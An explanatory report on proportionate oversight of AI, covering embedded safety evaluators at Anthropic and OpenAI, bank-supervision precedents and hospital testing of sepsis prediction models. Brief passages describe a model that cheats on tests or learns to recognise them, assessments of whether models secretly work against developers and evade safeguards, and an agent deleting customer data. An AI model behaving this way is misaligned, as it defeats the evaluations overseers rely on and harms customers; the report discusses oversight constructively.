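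Only the original developer can decide what goes into the training data, test for grave dangers before releasing the weights, and withhold them if the results are bad. It can also offer the model as a hosted service for a few months before release, when it can still correct or withdraw the model. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 before publishing its weights, but an interval of weeks gives outsiders little time for testing. Small institutions cannot make up for these steps if the developer skips them, even by working together.

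The university's responsibilities grow if it publishes its fine-tuned weights. If it trained the model on specialised virology papers, for example, its version may have a dangerous capability that the original lacked, and only the university can withhold that version. It should either have outside experts test for that capability before publishing the weights, or keep the weights private and offer access through its own server.

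## Bank supervision: a precedent that varies with size

Universities and rival developers can't see what a developer did before it released a model. Amodei wants outsiders to check this from inside the frontier companies, and compares them to the supervisors who work alongside the staff of some banks. Only the largest banks have supervisors on site all year, while a sound small bank may go 18 months between examinations, so the comparison also bears on how much oversight small AI users need.

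### What embedded evaluators look at

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would check a company's safety commitments, report incidents and assess how the company trains its models. Anthropic expects them to observe models during development, follow the decisions behind those models and talk directly to employees, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. An ordinary outside tester, by contrast, gets a finished model and tries to make it misbehave.

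If a finished model passes every test for cheating, an embedded evaluator might still learn that an earlier version cheated and that staff trained it on similar tests until it passed. An outsider with access only to the finished model might never think to ask whether it has stopped cheating or has only learned to recognise the tests.

Six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies.

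METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what it had to leave out. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, does need approval to publish.

These terms are recent. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, ten days before Anthropic announced the METR arrangement, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. No law sets the terms, so a company could tighten them again within days.

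### Four assessors at OpenAI

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. The details below also come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the agreements at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
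|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | six people for four months |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | one run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | six weeks, with a follow-up planned for 2027; no publication of results about internal-only models |
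| Goodfire | the internal workings of models during training | works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

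Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The four studies may still find serious problems, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But as thezvi notes, none of the studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so they would be of little use for verifying a promise to slow down, which was Amodei's main reason for wanting evaluators inside.

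### Who pays the evaluators, and who can overrule them

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their evaluation partnership, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The report gives no contract price and doesn't support The American Conservative's claim that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion. The figure of $200 million a year derived from that claim is therefore not a reliable guide to the cost of an evaluation.

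Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. Accenture would have difficulty meeting that standard because Anthropic had already announced a commercial partnership in which the two companies would jointly fund a centre inside Accenture to design products based on Claude. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

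Industry money also pays for much bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gets most of its income from fees it charges those banks. The difference is that a bank can't withhold the fee because it dislikes its examiners' findings, or negotiate which records they may read. Examiners can also demand changes, which their agency can enforce.

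METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic but can't order the company to do anything. Bank examiners can order banks to act, but their reports and ratings are normally confidential. Clubic reports that Anthropic admits the comparison with banks is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier lab. Krell's firm sells security services, but his staffing comparison is hard to dispute.

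Even legal powers don't help if supervisors are slow to use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that supervisors hadn't fully understood the bank's weaknesses and hadn't done enough to make the bank fix the ones they had found. An evaluator who can only publish findings depends even more on others to act.

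### How supervision changes with the size of a bank

US law requires a full on-site examination of every federally insured bank, normally at least once every 12 months. Small banks in sound condition can be examined every 18 months instead. Congress raised the asset limit for this longer interval from $1 billion to $3 billion in 2018.

| Bank | How examiners work | Longest interval between full examinations |
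|---|---|---|
| One of the largest banks | resident examiners review parts of the bank throughout the year | 12 months |
| Any other bank that doesn't qualify for the longer interval | a team visits periodically | 12 months |
| A sound bank with less than $3 billion in assets | a team visits periodically | 18 months |

To count as sound for this purpose, a bank needs enough capital, good management and one of the two best overall ratings on a five-point scale. It must not be under a formal enforcement order or have recently changed owners. A bank with $800 million in assets loses the longer interval if its rating falls to 3, even if it has not grown. Banks of every size file financial reports each quarter, so supervisors have some information between visits.

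Supervisors watch the largest banks most closely because their failure can spread. They owe money to other banks, and a sudden sale of their assets pushes down the value of similar assets elsewhere. Frightened depositors may also withdraw money from banks that look similar.

Silicon Valley Bank was only the sixteenth-largest US bank, but the government protected even its uninsured depositors because it feared runs on other banks. The bank's assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it moved to a more demanding supervisory group late in that growth. A size threshold works badly for an institution that grows faster than its supervisors can adjust. This is a particular problem for AI because a small company can rent far more computing power or give its agent far broader permissions within a day.

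### When small institutions fail together

Small banks can cause a crisis without any large bank failing. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), 1,043 US savings and loan associations, with average assets of about $500 million, failed between 1986 and 1995. Many had made fixed-rate loans lasting decades and then had to pay depositors much more when interest rates rose. Some tried to recover through riskier lending. The cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

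A shared AI model could create a similar common weakness. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks have one in the same year is about 0.3%. If all the banks use the same model and every failure comes from a fault in it, there is a 1% chance per year that all 100 have a failure at once. The average is one failure a year in both cases, and an examiner who visited a single bank would see the same 1% risk.

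For example, a model might consistently miss signs of trouble in restaurants' accounts. If 500 banks used it and each lost $4 million on restaurant loans as a result, no single loss would look remarkable, but the total would be $2 billion.

The calculation exaggerates how similar the banks are. One bank may let the model recommend loans, while another uses it only to correct spelling, and a loan officer who reads the accounts may catch what the model missed. Losses also don't spread from bank to bank merely because the banks rent the same model. But the number of banks relying on the model for the same decision matters more than the size of any one bank, and supervisors can't learn that number from separate examinations unless someone combines the results.

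Bank regulators already have a partial remedy. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they can examine certain services that an outside company performs for banks as if the banks performed them themselves. They use this power to examine large suppliers of software that thousands of small banks share. It is less clear how far the power would extend to a frontier developer that sells a general-purpose model to banks and other customers. If it did apply, regulators could use one examination to answer questions that every small bank now has to ask the supplier separately.

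Embedded evaluators don't fill this gap. Their work at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly concerns misalignment, safeguards and dangerous capabilities, and a model can do well on tests of all three but still misread a restaurant's accounts. Accenture may come closest to filling the gap, because Anthropic says the firm will bring its knowledge of how businesses use AI to the evaluations, but that knowledge comes from the same kind of commercial work that makes Accenture's independence doubtful.

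### The rules for models at small banks

In 2011, long before today's chatbots, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance to banks on "model risk", the risk of loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The guidance centers on validation, in which people who didn't build a model check its logic, its data and whether its predictions come true.

Some small banks took this to mean they had to validate every model every year. In October 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks, which it defined for this purpose as banks with up to $30 billion in assets, do not have to do this. They can choose how often and how thoroughly to validate a model based on their risks and how much they rely on it. Examiners won't criticise a bank solely for the frequency or scope of its validation if the bank's choice was reasonable.

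In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. They expect the new version to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many models or complex ones. It covers conventional statistical models and AI, except generative AI and agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to include.

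Suppose the $800 million bank has a statistical model that estimates whether borrowers will repay, and rents a language model that summarises loan applications. The new guidance covers statistical models like this one, although it is aimed mainly at larger banks. It doesn't cover the language model at a bank of any size. A loan officer could still reject a good borrower because a summary left out half of the applicant's income.

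The language model is still regulated despite the exclusion. The bank must operate safely, protect customers' data and obey the laws against discrimination in lending. It must also be able to give a rejected applicant specific reasons, and saying that the model's summary looked weak would not be specific enough. But the bank lacks detailed guidance on how to test such a model, which a small bank needs more than a large one with its own specialists.

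### When the bank can't inspect the supplier's model

In June 2023 the three agencies issued joint guidance that holds a bank responsible for work it gives to outside suppliers. The agencies expect more care where a supplier supports a critical activity, and the guidance describes stages from choosing the supplier to ending the contract. The agencies also acknowledge that a bank may not get all the information it wants, in which case it can look for other evidence, add its own controls, or choose a different supplier.

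For the $800 million bank, the most useful evidence is how the language model performs on the bank's own files. The bank could have the model summarise 200 random closed applications and ask loan officers to compare each summary with the documents. If they find no serious errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%, because 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With 1,000 applications a year, up to 15 summaries could still contain a serious error, so an officer should read the original documents before the bank rejects an applicant.

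The test is valid only for the model the bank tested. A supplier might replace a hosted model several times between two examinations 18 months apart, so the contract should require notice of changes, and the bank should repeat the test after each change. The contract should also specify what the supplier may do with applicants' data and how quickly it must report a security failure. A small bank may have little power to negotiate with a frontier developer. If it can't get these terms, it can buy the model through a banking software company that offers them, or not use the model for lending.

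Banks can also share the testing. If 50 banks each tested 200 files with the same model version and instructions, and found no serious errors, the combined 10,000 files would put the likely upper limit on the serious error rate at about 0.03%. The banks could exchange results without exchanging customers' files. Each bank would still have to check that its own applications resembled the others', since a model that is accurate on salaried workers' applications may be inaccurate on farmers'.

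### Proportionate oversight outside banking

Bank supervision is a precedent for lighter oversight of small institutions, but not for exempting them. Examiners inspect even the smallest insured banks, and they inspect a small bank in poor condition more often than a sound one. By the same reasoning, the 60-person software company deserves closer checks than the accountancy firm because its agent can change live systems, and even closer checks if that agent has already deleted a customer's data.

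Bank supervision is a weaker precedent for who should do the checking. The government examines small banks partly because it insures their deposits, so the public has money at stake in each of them. It doesn't guarantee the accountancy firm's work, and sending examiners to every business that rents a chatbot would cost far more than the harm it could prevent. A client, insurer or professional body can ask most of these firms for evidence of their controls. Public examiners would be more useful at the few suppliers whose models thousands of these firms use.

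## Hospitals: who has the means to test the AI they use

The $800 million bank could learn a lot about its language model from 200 closed loan files. A hospital that wants to know how well a model recognises a rare condition may need the records of more than 12,000 patients, and a small hospital takes years to admit that many. US surveys show that hospitals differ widely in whether they test their models, though a shortage of patients is only one of the reasons.

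### How many hospitals test their models

The best-known figures come from a study that Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. It analyzed responses from 2,425 acute-care hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association (AHA) survey. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of deteriorating or missing an appointment. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested for bias, meaning whether a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others.

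These figures probably count only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025), a federal analysis of the same survey, reports nearly the same shares for hospitals that had done so. It also reports that 80% of the hospitals had tested at least a few models for accuracy and 73% had tested at least a few for bias.

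Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system, as Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports. The next year's survey shows the last of these differences growing:

| | Independent, 2023 | Independent, 2024 | In a hospital system, 2023 | In a hospital system, 2024 |
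|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use predictive models | 31% | 37% | 81% | 86% |
| Of these, tested most or all for accuracy | 44% | 41% | 66% | 76% |
| Of these, tested most or all for bias | 30% | 31% | 46% | 62% |
| Of these, monitor most or all after launch | not asked | 38% | not asked | 62% |

The drop from 44% to 41% is within the margin of error, which is about seven points because only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample had models. But hospitals in systems clearly improved in a year when independent hospitals did not.

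Based on the table, about 22% of all independent hospitals (0.37 × 0.59) and 21% of all hospitals in systems (0.86 × 0.24) had predictive models but did not report testing most of them for accuracy. The bigger difference is that most independent hospitals had no predictive model, while most hospitals in systems had at least one.

Many hospitals may not know what they have tested. In 2024, 15% of hospitals with models answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy testing, and only about 3% said they had tested none. The survey was addressed to the person at each hospital who knew most about its information technology. Nong and colleagues suggest reasons for not testing that include cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires testing, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias,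 study says*.

Generative AI has since overtaken predictive models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI and 69% used predictive models. Use of generative AI built into the electronic health record almost doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*) to 61% in 2025. The paper describes the 77% as more than double the previous year's rate, but the 31.5% covers only these built-in tools.

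The most common tool, at 73% of hospitals, drafts a note from a recording of the consultation. Critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive models. Richwine and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the use of generative AI. They don't report how many hospitals test their generative tools, so it is unknown whether testing at small hospitals has kept up with use.

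### A sepsis model that did worse in other hospitals

A model can work well where its developer tested it and badly elsewhere. The best-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught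 33% of roughly 2,500 sepsis cases and missed about 1,700. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A hospital can therefore learn little about its own wards from a supplier's figure, even when the figure is correct.

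*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) later combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the sites were hospitals in one network, where the results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. At the hospital with 0.54, the model did little better than chance, and the hospital couldn't have learned this from the average.

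In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases without any sign of a problem.

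The new version also raises many false alarms. Depending on the site, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. All four systems had fine-tuned it first, so the study doesn't show how it performs at a hospital that uses it without fine-tuning. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

### How many patients a test needs

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model catches. To estimate it, a hospital needs patients who really had the condition, and the number depends on how precise the answer has to be:

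true cases needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the hospital needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246 true cases. If 2% of patients have the condition, it has to examine about 12,300 patients' records.

That standard is not unusually strict. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 cases and ideally 200 or more, and other statisticians prefer more than 250.

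| True cases | Patients examined | Margin around 80% | Hospital with 3,000 admissions a year | System with 100,000 admissions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | ±18 points | 4 months | 4 days |
| 60 | 3,000 | ±10 points | 1 year | 11 days |
| 246 | 12,300 | ±5 points | about 4 years | about 6 weeks |

A grant could pay for a statistician and better software, but it wouldn't bring the small hospital more patients with sepsis. The hospital could save time by running the model on records from the past four years, if the supplier allows it. But the result would partly reflect how the hospital used to treat and record sepsis, and the supplier might replace the model soon afterwards.

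Testing for bias takes even longer. If an ethnic group makes up a tenth of the patients, the small hospital needs about 41 years to estimate the model's sensitivity for that group to within 5 points, while the large system needs about 15 months.

### What national guidance asks of a small hospital

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US health systems, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is voluntary.

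The guidance has no separate rules for small hospitals. It recommends that every hospital find out whether a tool's developer tested it for the kinds of patients the hospital serves, make sure someone has tuned or tested it on local data, and keep checking it after launch.

A hospital doesn't need a separate AI team for this work, however, and can give it to its existing quality or patient safety staff. It should name a lead with suitable technical expertise, ideally in AI. Monitoring should be "risk-based and scaled to your setting", with tools that influence clinical decisions checked more often than tools that help with paperwork. The supplier can do some of the monitoring if the contract provides for it.

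This guidance is sensible, but it leaves out the hardest part: how many cases a local test needs, how accurate a tool has to be, and what a hospital with 60 sepsis cases a year should do if it can't get a reliable answer.

CHAI followed up in May 2026 with more detailed playbooks, which its chief executive described as usable "regardless of resource level" (Coalition for Health AI, 2026). The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification that is also open to critical access hospitals. It covers how a hospital manages AI and doesn't validate individual tools (Joint Commission, 2026), so a hospital with good procedures could be certified while using a sepsis model that performs poorly.

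The Joint Commission's leaders say they designed the certification for small rural clinics as well as major systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). The first organisation to receive it, in July, was Hackensack Meridian Health, an 18-hospital system in New Jersey that already had several AI committees (TechTarget, *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*). One early applicant proves little, but a small hospital would have far more to set up before applying.

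### Testing with few patients

A small hospital can find out within months whether a model fails badly, though it can't measure sensitivity precisely within a year. Suppose it decides in advance to reject a sepsis model that catches 10 or fewer of the first 20 cases. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail this test about once in 400 times. A model with 33% sensitivity, like the one at Michigan in 2021, would fail about 96% of the time. The test is weak for models in between, since one with 60% sensitivity would pass about three times out of four.

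The safest way to collect those 20 cases is a silent trial. The model scores every patient for four months, but nobody treating the patients sees the scores. Afterwards, a doctor or nurse who also hasn't seen the scores uses the records to identify who had sepsis, and a colleague counts how many of those patients the model would have flagged in time. The drawback is that, if the model is good, patients go without its help during the trial.

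A silent trial also avoids a distortion that arises once alerts are live. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers often use those same orders to decide whether a patient had sepsis, so the model partly creates the evidence that it was right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study of four health systems. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

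Small hospitals have to combine their results to get a precise figure. Twenty hospitals with 3,000 admissions each a year would reach 12,300 patients in about 11 weeks. As in the banks' shared tests, each hospital would report only its results, in this case how many patients had sepsis and how many of those the model caught. The four health systems similarly ran a separate analysis at each site. All 20 hospitals would need to use the same model version, alert setting and definition of sepsis.

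But a pooled average can hide a bad result. If the model catches 90% of cases at ten of the hospitals and 70% at the other ten, the combined figure is 80%, which is wrong for all of them. Pooling works best among hospitals with similar patients, and each hospital should still run the 20-case test to see whether it is an exception.

The supplier is often better placed than the hospitals to organise this testing. Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 90% of critical access hospitals with predictive models used at least some from their electronic records supplier. That supplier could run one test at hundreds of similar hospitals and give each its own result. The same reasoning supports examining a software supplier to banks once instead of asking every bank to examine it.

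The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend that, before buying a tool, a hospital ask how the supplier tested it, on which patients, and whether the supplier will tune or test it on a sample like the hospital's own. The hospital should also ask what any quoted performance figure measures. At Michigan, the second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.82 when researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 0.75 when they judged each risk score by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

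Choosing a narrower use can make an AI tool much easier to test. A tool that drafts consultation notes produces one at every visit, so a clinic with 40 visits a day has 200 notes to check within a working week. The hospital can then find out how often the tool makes mistakes without waiting for cases of a rare illness. The doctor can correct each note the same day, while they still remember the conversation. The notes still need care, because a wrong dose or a missing allergy could harm the patient later.

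Being small is sometimes an advantage after launch. A hospital with about five sepsis cases a month can have a nurse review every one and look into each that the model missed, which would be hard for a system with 2,000 cases a year. The hospital can also count alerts without knowing which patients had sepsis. If the model normally flags 15 of 250 patients a month and suddenly flags 30, chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The supplier may have changed the model, or a laboratory may have started reporting results in different units.

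A hospital that sees a single strange failure may mistake it for bad luck. The guidance therefore encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent body, which can notice when several hospitals have the same problem. Reporting takes a small hospital little effort and lets it learn from problems it wouldn't have found alone.

### Does a lack of resources excuse a hospital or restrict it?

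The sample-size problem supports two opposite conclusions. A small hospital can't do the testing a large one can, so perhaps the law and professional standards should require less of it. Or perhaps a hospital that can't check a system shouldn't use it where patients could be harmed.

The argument for requiring less testing is that patients lose out when a hospital goes without AI. AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that when rural and independent hospitals with vulnerable patients fall behind in technology, the care they provide can fall behind too. If a strict testing duty led such a hospital to give up a good sepsis model, some patients would get antibiotics later. Small hospitals also don't repeat the clinical trials of the drugs they give, so requiring them to test somebody else's model may seem excessive.

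The comparison with drugs is only partly right. Patients respond differently to a drug, but its effect doesn't usually depend on how a hospital records laboratory results. The sepsis model's results varied greatly between hospitals, even within one network. If a supplier could show consistent results at 20 hospitals with similar patients, equipment and routines, a small hospital would have much less need to run its own test.

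The case for restriction resembles the case for the EU's duties on small deployers, since a patient with missed sepsis is just as ill in a small hospital as in a large one. Hospitals with fewer resources are also more likely to miss an error.

An untested model can do more harm if it replaces some of ordinary care than if it adds to it. Suppose staff at the small hospital recognise 42 of its 60 yearly sepsis cases in time, and a poor model catches a third of all cases, independently of what the staff notice. If staff keep checking patients as before, the model catches about 6 of the 18 cases they miss, bringing the total to about 48. If they rely on the model instead of their own checks, the total falls to 20.

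Even as an addition, the poor model might not be worth having. If it wrongly flags 17% of patients without sepsis, as it did at Michigan, the hospital gets about 500 false alarms a year, or more than 80 for each additional patient it helps. Staff who get used to ignoring alerts may also miss the correct ones.

Small hospitals therefore have a persuasive case for fewer committees, less paperwork and less precise local tests, but a much weaker one for using a tool that nobody has shown to work for patients like theirs. A small hospital could reasonably use a sepsis model as an extra warning after good results elsewhere and a silent trial of its own. It shouldn't let the model decide who gets fewer checks, or who goes home without follow-up, until pooled results show that this is safe.

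Such a restriction would be unfair to rural patients if nobody helped their hospitals meet it. Nong wants policymakers to make sure every hospital can evaluate the models it uses, and the *Health Affairs* study recommends financial incentives and technical support. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help build this capacity. Twenty rural hospitals working together could get a reliable answer in 11 weeks, while one alone would need four years, so the money would do more good in a shared testing service than in 20 separate grants.
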